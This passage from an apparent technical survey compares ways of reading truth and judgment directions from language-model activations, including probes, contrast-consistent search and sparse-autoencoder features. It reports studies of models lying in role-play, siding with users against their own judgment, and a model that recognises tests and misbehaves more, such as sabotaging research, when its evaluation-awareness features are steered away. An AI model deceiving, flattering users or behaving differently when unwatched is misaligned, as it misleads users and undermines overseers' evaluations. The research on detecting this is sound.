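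The best direction depends on what we want to do with it. For classifying more statements of the same kind, no linear score beats the corrected difference. But the correction relies on the correlation of 0.8. If the two entries vary independently in a new subject area, the plain difference has an AUROC of 0.94 and the corrected one 0.83. To erase the distinction between the groups, we should also use the plain difference. Removing the component along (2, 1) gives the two groups the same mean, and Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Belrose and colleagues that no linear probe can then do better than a constant guess. If we remove the component along (2, −1) instead, what remains still separates the groups with an AUROC of 0.84.

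The correction is also hard to estimate. An activation in Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 entries, so Σ contains about 8.4 million separate numbers. With fewer examples than entries, Σ has no inverse. Researchers fix this by adding a small constant to every variance, but the constant affects the result. In the example, adding 1 changes the corrected direction from (2, −1) to (8, 1), and adding more moves it closer to the plain difference.

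### Logistic regression

Logistic regression searches for the direction w and constant b that give the training labels the highest probability. It turns each activation x into a probability p = σ(w·x + b), where σ is the logistic function, and minimises

−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + λ‖w‖²

over all examples, with y = 1 for "true" and y = 0 for "false". The last term penalises large weights, and the researcher has to choose its strength λ.

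There is a close relation to the corrected difference. If the groups are equally large and follow normal distributions with the same covariance, Bayes' rule gives

log [ P(true | x) / P(false | x) ] = δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m),

where m is the midpoint between the means. With unlimited data and no penalty, logistic regression therefore also finds the direction Σ⁻¹δ, as Marks and Tegmark prove. In the example it would return (2, −1).

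Real datasets are limited. With 4,096 entries per activation and 1,000 examples, some direction nearly always classifies every training example correctly, whatever the labels are. Without a penalty, logistic regression then approaches the separator with the widest margin between the groups, whose position depends on the few examples closest to the boundary. Marks and Tegmark point out that logistic regression can mislead even if nothing in the data is confounded with truth. If a model stores truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that isn't at right angles to it, logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the unrelated feature. This improves classification, but the direction it finds is no longer the one along which the model stores truth.

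Examples are most likely to be scarce for the cases that matter most, such as replies in which a model contradicts its own judgment. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on one to ten positive examples. The positives were spam emails in one task and, in another, dishonest replies by Llama-3.3-70B to questions it had answered correctly in a neutral prompt. For the five best probes, adding many negative examples (1,750 emails or 340 replies) raised the AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty, compared with training on equal numbers of both classes. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was close to zero.

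One plausible explanation is that the negatives help to estimate how activations vary within a class, which is largely the same for both classes, while the positives are needed only for their mean. Tyagi and Heimersheim didn't test the corrected difference in means, which would be the most direct check of this. They also added spam emails written by GPT-4o-mini to the positives. Doubling the number of positives this way raised the AUROC by 0.026, but multiplying it by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, apparently because the probes learned the style of the generated text.

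### Three methods on one conflict

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) applied all three methods to conflicting instructions. In one case, the developer's system prompt asks for JSON, while the user asks for plain prose. The researchers tried to predict which instruction Llama-3.1-8B would follow, using its activation at the last token before the reply.

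| Method | Best layer | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 14 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 20 | 0.92 |
| Corrected difference | 26 | 0.97 |
| Classifier without activations | none | 0.80 |

The classifier in the last row was given only the type of conflict, the wording styles of the two instructions, and which instruction was in the system prompt. It does well because the model nearly always follows the user's instruction on some types of conflict and does so less often on others. The difference in means hardly improves on this classifier, so a researcher who had tried only the difference in means might have concluded that the activations contain nothing beyond a description of the prompt.

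The corrected difference is 17 points better than this baseline, which is a much fairer comparison than chance. But the baseline only adds up the effects of its inputs, so it can't capture a wording that matters only for certain conflicts. The activations can reflect such combinations, so part of the 17 points may still come from features of the prompt.

The three directions had little in common. Averaged over layers, the absolute cosine was 0.022 between the plain and the corrected difference, 0.069 between the plain difference and logistic regression, and 0.296 between the corrected difference and logistic regression. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.012.

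The cosines don't establish that the methods found different signals. The plain difference δ describes how the groups differ, and the corrected difference Σ⁻¹δ describes how best to tell them apart, so the two can be almost perpendicular even when there is only one signal. If κ is the ratio between the largest and the smallest variance along any direction, their cosine can be as low as 2√κ/(1 + κ). In the example with two entries, the variances range from 0.2 to 1.8, so κ is 9 and the limit is 0.6, which is the value we found. With κ = 10,000, the limit would be 0.02. The two differences still aren't interchangeable, because the corrected one steered the model poorly even though it separated the outcomes best on the conflicts used for steering.

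### Why probes fail on negated statements

When a probe has to work on a new kind of sentence, the choice of examples matters more than the choice of formula. In Levinstein and Herrmann's negation test, probes trained only on affirmative statements correctly classified 37% to 41% of the negated scientific facts, depending on the layer. These probes tended to give the opposite of the right verdict, whereas a probe that simply couldn't process negation would be right about half the time.

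A probe trained only on affirmative statements could learn either whether a statement is true or whether its words belong together. "Paris is in France" is both true and a pairing of names that belong together. In "Paris is not in France" the names still belong together, but the statement is false. Marks and Tegmark found the same pattern in the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a text. The correlation between truth and log probability was 0.85 for statements about the locations of cities but −0.63 for the negated versions, since "France" remains the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in".

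Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this into a formula. They approximate the activation of a statement as

a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the mean activation for the topic and sentence type, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The vector t_P depends on whether the sentence is negated: among affirmative statements the true ones lie further along it, and among negated statements the false ones do. The product τp is +1 exactly when the statement without its "not" would be true, so we can think of t_P as the direction for whether two terms in a statement, such as "Paris" and "France", belong together.

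For example, let μ be zero, t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). A difference in means fitted only to affirmative statements then points along t_G + t_P = (1, 2).

| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 2) | Score along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

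Along (1, 2), the affirmative statements come out right and the negated ones come out reversed. In general, the average gap between true and false negated statements along this direction is

2 (t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 2 (‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²).

If t_G is the longer vector, the probe transfers to negated statements with some loss. If the two have the same length, it is at chance, and if t_P is longer, its verdicts are reversed. (Levinstein and Herrmann's probes were small neural networks, so this describes their case only roughly.)

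In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, a study of small models, Vicidomini (2026) fitted a direction to affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its AUROC was 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, a nearly complete reversal. The general direction t_G scored 0.954 on the same negated statements. The truth directions fitted to affirmative and to negated statements had a cosine of −0.415, so by the formula above, t_P is longer than t_G in this model.

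Bürger and colleagues fit the formula's two vectors, t_G and t_P, to the activations by least squares. With equal numbers of the four kinds of statement, t_G is half the difference in means between all true and all false statements, because the t_P terms cancel. So most of the improvement comes from balancing the examples, which doesn't require a new fitting method. Their classifier also fits a direction that separates affirmative from negated sentences, and uses it to shift the cut-off between "true" and "false".

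They compared this classifier with other methods on Llama-3-8B. One test used statements about topics left out of training. In another, the model played characters such as an estate agent who hides a termite problem, and the probes had to distinguish 49 clear lies from 55 clearly truthful replies.

| Method | New topics | Lies in role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Bürger and colleagues' classifier | 93.9% | 93.8% |
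| Difference in means | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 84.8% | 73% |

Logistic regression was the most accurate method on statements that resembled its training data, but its accuracy fell much more than that of the two mean-based methods when the material changed. We would expect this from a method that exploits correlations within the training data. However, the role-play test is small, and the probes read the activation at the last token of the lie. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) found that truth probes transferred well between short conversations that end on a lie, but poorly to longer ones where the lie comes earlier. Adding a fixed phrase to the end of every conversation improved this transfer considerably.

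Even two directions may not capture every feature that correlates with truth. When Bürger and colleagues removed both t_G and t_P, they could still separate true from false statements about cities, but the direction they found failed on other topics. They conclude that the model has additional features that correlate with truth only within one topic, which is another reason to train on several topics in equal numbers. Also, because they labeled statements by whether they are factually true, and the statements are so easy, t_G could just as well be a direction for the model's own judgment or for what most people believe.

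### When the model matters more than the probe

If the relative length of t_G and t_P decides whether a probe transfers, the same training procedure should succeed on some models and fail on others. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with the version of Llama-3.1-70B trained to follow instructions. From Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, a simple linear probe performed about as well as a neural network.

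Bao and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency lies in the language models and that Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong to blame the probes. The comparison across models partly supports this, but they count any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, and a probe at 0.55 would be of little use. They also didn't test LLaMA 30B, the model in which Levinstein and Herrmann found the failure. The choice of layer matters too, since Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks.

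Bao and colleagues also ran a control in which they replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers. Probes on the randomised model had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 on new statements about animals, compared with 1.0 on the trained model, so the probes can't have created the separation by themselves. We can't infer from this control what the trained model represents, because a direction for familiar word pairs would also disappear from a randomised model.

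Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false comparisons of numbers also depends on the model. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separate in the opposite direction from statements of the form "x is smaller than y". In LLaMA-2-70B, both kinds separate in the same direction. Training on both kinds together improved transfer even to unrelated subjects. Like adding negations, this cancels features that correlate positively with truth in one half of the data and negatively in the other.

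### The first principal component

The methods above need to know which statements are true. Principal component analysis needs only pairs of statements with opposite truth values, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". For each pair i we subtract one activation from the other to get a difference dᵢ. The first principal component is the direction v of length 1 that maximises

Σ (v·dᵢ)²

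(Some versions subtract the mean difference first.) Swapping the statements in a pair reverses the sign of dᵢ but doesn't change its square, so the method finds the same line whichever statement comes first. A researcher needs labels only to decide which end of the line means "true". On 45 pairs of well-known facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini obtained an AUROC of 0.938 with this method and 0.989 with logistic regression. On a more varied set that mixed obscure facts with common misconceptions, this method scored 0.638 and logistic regression scored 0.841.

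Its weak point is that the component follows whatever differs most between the two statements. Suppose half of the pairs are affirmative and half negated. In Bürger and colleagues' formula, the differences are then 2(t_G + t_P) and 2(t_G − t_P), and the average of (v·dᵢ)² is

4 [ (v·t_G)² + (v·t_P)² ].

If t_G and t_P are at right angles, the first principal component points along the longer one. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, where probes fitted to affirmative statements give reversed results on negated ones, that should be t_P. Vicidomini found that the first component had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. In Llama-3-8B, where Bürger and colleagues first averaged the activations within each topic, the first component matched t_G with a cosine of 0.98 and the second matched t_P with 0.97. The same procedure, applied to the same kinds of statement, can find a truth direction in one model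 and a quite different direction in another.

### Contrast-consistent search

A label taken from the facts is wrong for our purpose whenever the model is mistaken, so a method that needs no labels is attractive. Burns and colleagues designed contrast-consistent search (CCS), the label-free method described earlier, for this purpose. Before fitting, it subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the activations of all texts that end in "Yes", and does the same for "No", so that the last word alone no longer separates the two texts in a pair. It then fits the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the "Yes" text and the "No" text are true by minimising the loss given earlier:

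(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The probe's verdict on a question is "yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5.

These probabilities don't measure the model's confidence, because training pushes them towards 0 and 1 even for questions on which the model is undecided. The pair (0.6, 0.4) adds up to 1, so its loss of 0.16 comes entirely from the second term, while the pair (0.99, 0.01) has a loss of 0.0001. The reversed pair (0.01, 0.99) has the same loss, so the method can't determine which end of its direction stands for truth. Burns and colleagues report the better of the two readings on the test data, which is why the accuracy of CCS can't fall below 50%. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7% on the tasks where CCS averaged 71.2%.

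Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would satisfy both terms of the loss. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that a probe can satisfy both terms using any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, suppose a probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question with an even number of words, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for every other question. Both terms are then zero, but its outputs show only which questions have an even number of words. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could express such a rule or that training would find it.

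Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice. They asked Google DeepMind's Chinchilla-70B whether film reviews were positive, adding "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the others. All the unsupervised methods they tried, including one based on the first principal component, fell to chance accuracy at classifying the reviews. Many of the CCS probes instead predicted the added word perfectly. The CCS probes differed from one another only in their random starting values.

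A more realistic version of the experiment added the opinion of a character called Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They may have found the character's belief, but Farquhar and colleagues note that they may only have detected whether two words match, since Alice calls the review "positive" or "negative" and the prompt ends with one of the same two words.

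In a third experiment, Alice never stated an opinion on the text in question. The prompt only explained that she always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer on texts about companies but did well on other topics. This case is the most serious because a character's beliefs are as consistent under negation as the model's own, so adding more rules of logic to the loss wouldn't exclude the character's beliefs.

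CCS also made much the same predictions as the first principal component, which doesn't use the consistency condition. Farquhar and colleagues cite an analysis by Emmons, who found that the principal component was 97% to 98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments. Most of CCS's success therefore seems to come from the pairs of texts rather than its loss.

Researchers still use CCS, partly as a way to study consistency. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, keep its loss unchanged and check the resulting probe on pairs of opposed statements, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". Each statement gets a "Yes" and a "No" ending, which gives four probabilities: p⁺ and p⁻ for the harmless statement, q⁺ and q⁻ for the harmful one. Their contradiction index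 is

p⁺q⁺ + p⁻q⁻,

and it is high if the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. With p⁺ = 0.92, p⁻ = 0.08, q⁺ = 0.11 and q⁻ = 0.89, it is 0.17. Their other measure, polar consistency, is

½ [ (p⁺ − q⁻)² + (p⁻ − q⁺)² ],

with a minus sign in front if the probe prefers one statement when the ending is "Yes" and the other when it is "No". It is close to zero if accepting one statement goes with rejecting the other to the same degree. Here it is 0.001.

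Sadiekh and colleagues applied these measures to 16 models. As a control, they replaced every "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this changed the contradiction index by 0.322 on average and polar consistency by 0.274. The differences between negated and freely rephrased pairs were much smaller, at 0.073 and 0.030. The probes evidently respond to the meaning of "not" rather than just to an extra word.

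But these measures don't address Farquhar and colleagues' objection. Suppose a probe assigns a probability of 1 to the longer statement in each pair and 0 to the shorter one. Its CCS loss, contradiction index and polar consistency are then all zero, a perfect score. A probe that consistently assigned higher probabilities to the harmful statements would also do well. Only a test that varies the other property, such as length, separately could detect such a probe, as Farquhar and colleagues did with Alice's opinion.

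## Searching sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides a long list of directions, learned without labels from a model's activations on ordinary text. Researchers then search the list for a direction that matches the concept they care about. Because the list is fixed before the search, flaws in labeled examples can't change the directions in it. Such flaws can distort the result of a difference in means or a logistic regression, which computes a new direction from each set of examples. Researchers can find the model's own judgment with an SAE only if the list includes a direction for it.

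### How an SAE splits up an activation

The method assumes that a network represents more concepts than an activation has entries, by giving them directions that are almost at right angles to each other. Only a few of these concepts matter for any one token, so it should be possible to write each activation as a sum of a few directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tried this on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Their SAE has two steps. For an activation x, the encoder gives each feature i a strength

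fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ),

and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

The vector dᵢ is the feature's direction. Training adjusts eᵢ, bᵢ, dᵢ and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, so most strengths end up at zero. The penalty includes the factor ‖dᵢ‖ because otherwise the SAE could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction vector.

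This example uses the activation (3, 1) from the first section and an SAE with three features. For simplicity, each encoder vector equals its feature's direction, and c is zero.

| Direction | Score of (3, 1) along it | Encoder constant | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | −0.8 | 2.2 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 2.6 | −1.4 | 1.2 |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | −1.8 | 0 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 2.2 × (1, 0) + 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.92, 0.96), with a squared error of 0.008. The activation scores 2.6 along (0.6, 0.8), but the feature with that direction has a strength of only 1.2 because the feature for (1, 0) already accounts for much of the activation. A feature's strength and the score along its direction are different readouts, so a study should specify which one it uses.

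The penalty also makes strengths too small. If a single feature of length 1 reconstructs an activation that scores s along it, the loss is lowest at a strength of f = s − λ/2 instead of s. Templeton and colleagues think this shrinkage significantly harms SAEs. Later designs avoid it by changing the sparsity rule. JumpReLU sets strengths below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, and TopK keeps only the k largest.

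Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens. The researchers still think they are probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature in the model.

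What the reconstruction leaves out may matter too. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replace the activation at one layer with its reconstruction, run the remaining layers as usual, and measure how much worse the model predicts text. They turn this into an upper bound on the original model's average loss:

loss ≤ loss using a fixed pool of features + change in loss from reconstruction + Δη

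Here η is the probability that a new text needs a feature outside the pool, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. In Llama-3-8B, the bound was tighter at later layers, partly because reconstruction was better there. The choice of layer made much less difference in GPT-2 Small.

An SAE must do well on this test to be trusted, but that isn't enough for our purpose. The loss is averaged over ordinary text, where a model's judgment about whether a user is mistaken affects few words, so an SAE could omit that judgment and the loss would barely change.

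### Choosing a feature

Researchers most often choose candidate features by comparing averages. They subtract each feature's mean strength on false statements from its mean strength on true ones and keep the features with the largest absolute differences. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) selects features this way before fitting a probe to them.

This is fast even with a million features, but features have different scales. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that a feature with large values can rank high even if it hardly separates the classes. Suppose one feature averages 20 on true statements and 17 on false ones, with a standard deviation of 15 within each class. Another averages 0.9 and 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The first has the larger difference, 3 against 0.8. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation solves this problem,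 giving 0.2 for the first feature and 2.7 for the second.

Ranking features by their average difference in activation between true and false statements doesn't help if the SAE has split the judgment into several features. One feature might be active on false statements about geography and another on false statements about arithmetic. Each then has a small average difference on a set that mixes topics, and both could rank below a feature for sentence length.

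A sparse regression can combine such features. This is a logistic regression on the feature strengths, with the penalty λ Σ |wᵢ| instead of λ‖w‖². Unlike the squared penalty, this one sets most weights to exactly zero, which leaves a short list of features. But the list can be somewhat arbitrary. If two features are nearly always active together, one can replace the other with little effect on the fit, and a small change in the examples may decide which of them stays on the list. The feature that drops out may be the one the model uses.

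A researcher who already has a probe can instead compute the cosine between its direction and that of every feature, perhaps to choose which features to ablate. Which features are closest depends on the probe. In the conflict experiment of Balp-Straffon and colleagues, the plain and the corrected difference in means were almost perpendicular, so they would match different features. Some matches in a large dictionary also occur by chance. In 4,096 dimensions, the best of 131,000 random directions would typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.07 with the probe.

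Real matches can also be weak. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features that mark whether a question is answerable. Probes they fitted to different samples of the data were very similar to each other, but the best SAE features were only slightly similar to the probes and even less similar to one another.

The last method needs no labeled examples. A language model reads texts on which a feature is active and writes a short description of the feature, and researchers search these descriptions. Kantamneni and colleagues found several kinds of error in the descriptions. The best feature for a dataset about Italy had an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a search for "Italy" would have missed it. Another feature had the accurate description "mentions of living rooms" and an AUROC of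 0.99 for detecting that phrase in English sentences. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the feature wasn't active on the French phrase.

Searching descriptions for "truth" or "lying" is riskier still, because descriptions are based on the texts' topics. A feature for discussions of lying would match the search even if it plays no role when the model itself makes a false statement. Templeton and colleagues, who found features related to lying and deception, warn that knowing about lies differs from telling them. A feature that represented the model's verdict of "false" might be active on wrong statements about rivers, taxes and chess, and a labeler looking only for a shared topic could easily mistake it for noise.

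### Features for names that a model recognises

The best example of a successful search is *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), in which Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for features that mark whether a model recognises a name. Such recognition is close to a judgment. They asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a name known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. These labels describe the model rather than the world, as labels for a judgment should.

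For every feature at every layer, Ferrando and colleagues computed a separation score at the last token of the name:

score = share of unknown names on which it is active − share of known names on which it is active

For features that mark known names, the two shares swap places. They then took each feature's lowest score across the four types of name and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. A feature that scores 0.9 on players, films and songs but 0.1 on cities would lose to one that scores 0.5 on all four. This rule builds in something like Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition. They also excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens.

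The best features came from the middle layers. The "known" feature in the smaller model was active on LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". The "unknown" feature was active on an invented player, Wilson Brown, and on the invented titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". As a check, Ferrando and colleagues collected 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" features were active more often on these titles, and the "known" features less often.

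They then steered the chat version of the smaller model while it answered 100 questions about unknown names, with ten random features as a control. Adding the "unknown" feature raised the refusal rate to almost 100% for every type of name. It also made the model decline to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to make up an answer to a question about Wilson Brown that it had declined to answer without steering.

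The steering vector was about twice as long as a typical activation at those layers, so it may have pushed the model into states that never occur naturally. A second experiment is better evidence that the model normally uses the direction. Ferrando and colleagues changed the weights so that no part of the model could write along the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

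They also traced part of the mechanism. When a model answers a question about a person, attention heads in later layers copy facts from the name to the end of the prompt. These heads attend less to unknown names than to known ones. Adding the "unknown" feature to a known name reduced the heads' attention to that name, and adding the "known" feature to an unknown name increased their attention to it.

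The SAEs were trained on the base model, yet their features controlled refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training reused an existing mechanism. The features had less influence on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When the researchers asked the smaller model whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering with the "known" feature pushed it only slightly further towards "yes".

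The feature reflects recognition of a name rather than a verdict on a statement, since it is active at the end of "LeBron James", before the sentence has claimed anything about him. It corresponds better to the third class of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, statements on which the model has no verdict. It may also partly track how familiar the name is as a piece of text, which usually goes together with knowing facts about the person.

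In a separate search, Ferrando and colleagues came closer to finding judgments about answers. They grouped questions by whether the chat model Gemma 2B had answered them correctly, then looked for features whose strength just before the answer differed most between the two groups, relative to the variation within each group. The best feature predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732. On ordinary text, it was active on passages about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. It seems to represent missing knowledge, so it probably wouldn't detect an error that the model makes with full confidence.

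### A sparse truth direction for flattery

In *The Hypocrisy Gap*, Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026) applied sparse regression to a problem much like the Sydney case. They showed three small models a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was factually correct, without mentioning any user's opinion. Each question appeared once with the right answer and once with a plausible wrong one. They recorded the SAE features at the last token of the prompt and fitted a sparse direction that separates the right answers from the wrong ones.

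In a second prompt, a user proposed the wrong answer. The model had to explain in a few sentences whether the user was right and end with a fixed verdict. The hypocrisy gap for a question is

H = T − F,

where T is the score of the true claim in the neutral prompt and F is the average score over the tokens of the reply. Shiromani and colleagues standardise both across questions. H is large when the model seems to accept the truth in the neutral prompt but its reply scores low. They compared H with a simpler measure, the difference between the log probabilities that the model assigns to the two possible verdicts directly after the prompt. The table gives the AUROC for detecting replies that side with the user. The last column reverses the sign of the simpler measure.

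| Model | H | Log-probability difference | Same, with its sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 0.732 | 0.424 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.549 | 0.452 | 0.548 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.588 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

H does better than the measure as defined in every row, but the reversed measure practically matches H on Qwen3-1.7B, where the 5–95% interval for H also includes 0.5. The comparison is also uneven because F averages over the whole reply, including the verdict, whereas the log-probability difference uses only the prompt. H can therefore be large because the model has just written that the user is correct.

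The Gemma result is large enough to be interesting, but it doesn't show that the SAE was responsible, because the main comparison doesn't include a probe on the raw activations. Shiromani and colleagues also warn that the direction may reflect correlations specific to the prompt template.

### Features that grow during training

All of these searches start from a concept, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports one that starts from a change in the model. Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from the later stage of training. It then ran an early snapshot and the final model on the same texts and listed the features whose average strength had increased most.

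Some of the texts were scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence. On one set of these scenarios, researchers labeled the feature that grew most "fake or suspicious content". Features for fictional content and machine-generated text were also among the ten that grew most on some sets. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model increasingly represented such scenarios as artificial.

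To test this, the researchers steered the model away from ten SAE features. Four came from the list of growing features, and they found the other six less systematically, such as by alignment with contrast vectors. They also used four contrast vectors directly, each from a pair of prompts such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

On 100 tempting scenarios, the unsteered model never misbehaved, and more than 80% of the time it wrote that it was in a test. Steering with any of the 14 directions made these remarks less frequent, and some directions raised the rate of misbehaviour, to 8–9% at most. Ten random features of the same length had smaller effects on the remarks and caused no misbehaviour. Misbehaviour rose to a few percent in a set of scenarios about sabotaging research but stayed at zero in a set about financial crimes.

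Anthropic also checked whether the growing features predict behaviour without steering. It sampled 1,000 responses from an earlier snapshot, because too few of the final model's responses avoided mentioning that it was being tested. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, the features only weakly distinguished good behaviour from bad. Steering along a direction can therefore change behaviour even if that direction explains little of the natural variation in behaviour.

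The "fake or suspicious content" feature also shows how much a feature's label depends on interpretation. It activates strongly around false statements and invented terms, and it raises the probability of words such as "fake" and "fraud". Someone looking for the model's judgment that a statement is false might well have picked the same feature and labeled it differently.

### SAE features against plain probes

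If SAE features match the concepts a model uses, a probe that combines a few of them should need less data and make fewer mistakes than a probe on the raw activation. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as spotting front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence implies another. Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose mean activations differed most between the two classes and fitted a sparse logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations.

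Counting wins on the test data would favour whichever side has more variants to try. The study therefore simulated a researcher who tries every method, keeps the one with the best score on validation data, and only then looks at the test data. It measured whether this researcher would do better with SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered the average test score.

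Results were similar in the harder conditions, where SAEs should have helped most. With few examples or very unequal classes, SAE probes had the best validation scores on as many as 40 tasks but gave no meaningful improvement on average. They also did no better than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example because it was in another language, logistic regression often did better than the SAE probes.

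An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues reported a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this advantage may have arisen because the SAE probes drew on the whole text while the standard methods read only the last token. When both read only the last token, SAE probes beat the standard methods on 2.2% of tasks. That share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text. It fell to 8.7% when the standard methods could also use the whole text, through a probe that learns which tokens to weight.

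One result in the study is more favourable to SAEs and directly relevant to finding a model's judgment. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that many labels seemed wrong in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They asked three large language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. On the mislabeled sentences, a single SAE feature that seemed to detect ungrammatical text matched the majority vote much more often than logistic regression did.

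A plausible explanation is that a fitted probe learns to reproduce the errors in its labels, while a feature's direction is already fixed before anyone looks at the labels. Truth labels are "wrong" in just this way whenever a model is mistaken. If the model's judgment has a feature of its own, that feature could follow the judgment on the very examples where a fitted probe bends towards the facts. (Logistic regression was also able to reveal that the dataset had bad labels, so the advantage is one of degree.)

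Finding the feature is still difficult. Heindrich and colleagues gave passages to Gemma 2, each with a question that the passage either did or didn't answer. The best single features had an accuracy of about 0.8 on this material, and linear probes about 0.9. Both gave inconsistent results on other material, which included yes-or-no questions, equations with an undefined variable, and questions about the age of real and invented celebrities. A few of the top features matched the probe on a similar set of passages, and some did fairly well on the celebrity questions, where the probe did badly. The features did poorly on the yes-or-no questions.

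At an earlier layer, the SAE contained good features for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but different features had ranked highest on the original passages. Using several features together improved accuracy on the original passages but did no better than the best single feature in the other domains. So at least part of the problem was how the features were selected, and more data from a single domain can't be expected to fix that.

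*The Confidence Manifold* reports weaker results for correctness. In an SAE for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 307 of 24,576 features correlated significantly with whether an answer was correct, but the best one explained less than 6% of the variance, compared with more than 35% for a linear probe. Features associated with wrong answers included hedging and abstract concepts, and those associated with right answers included names and numbers. These associations could easily reflect differences in how the answers are written.

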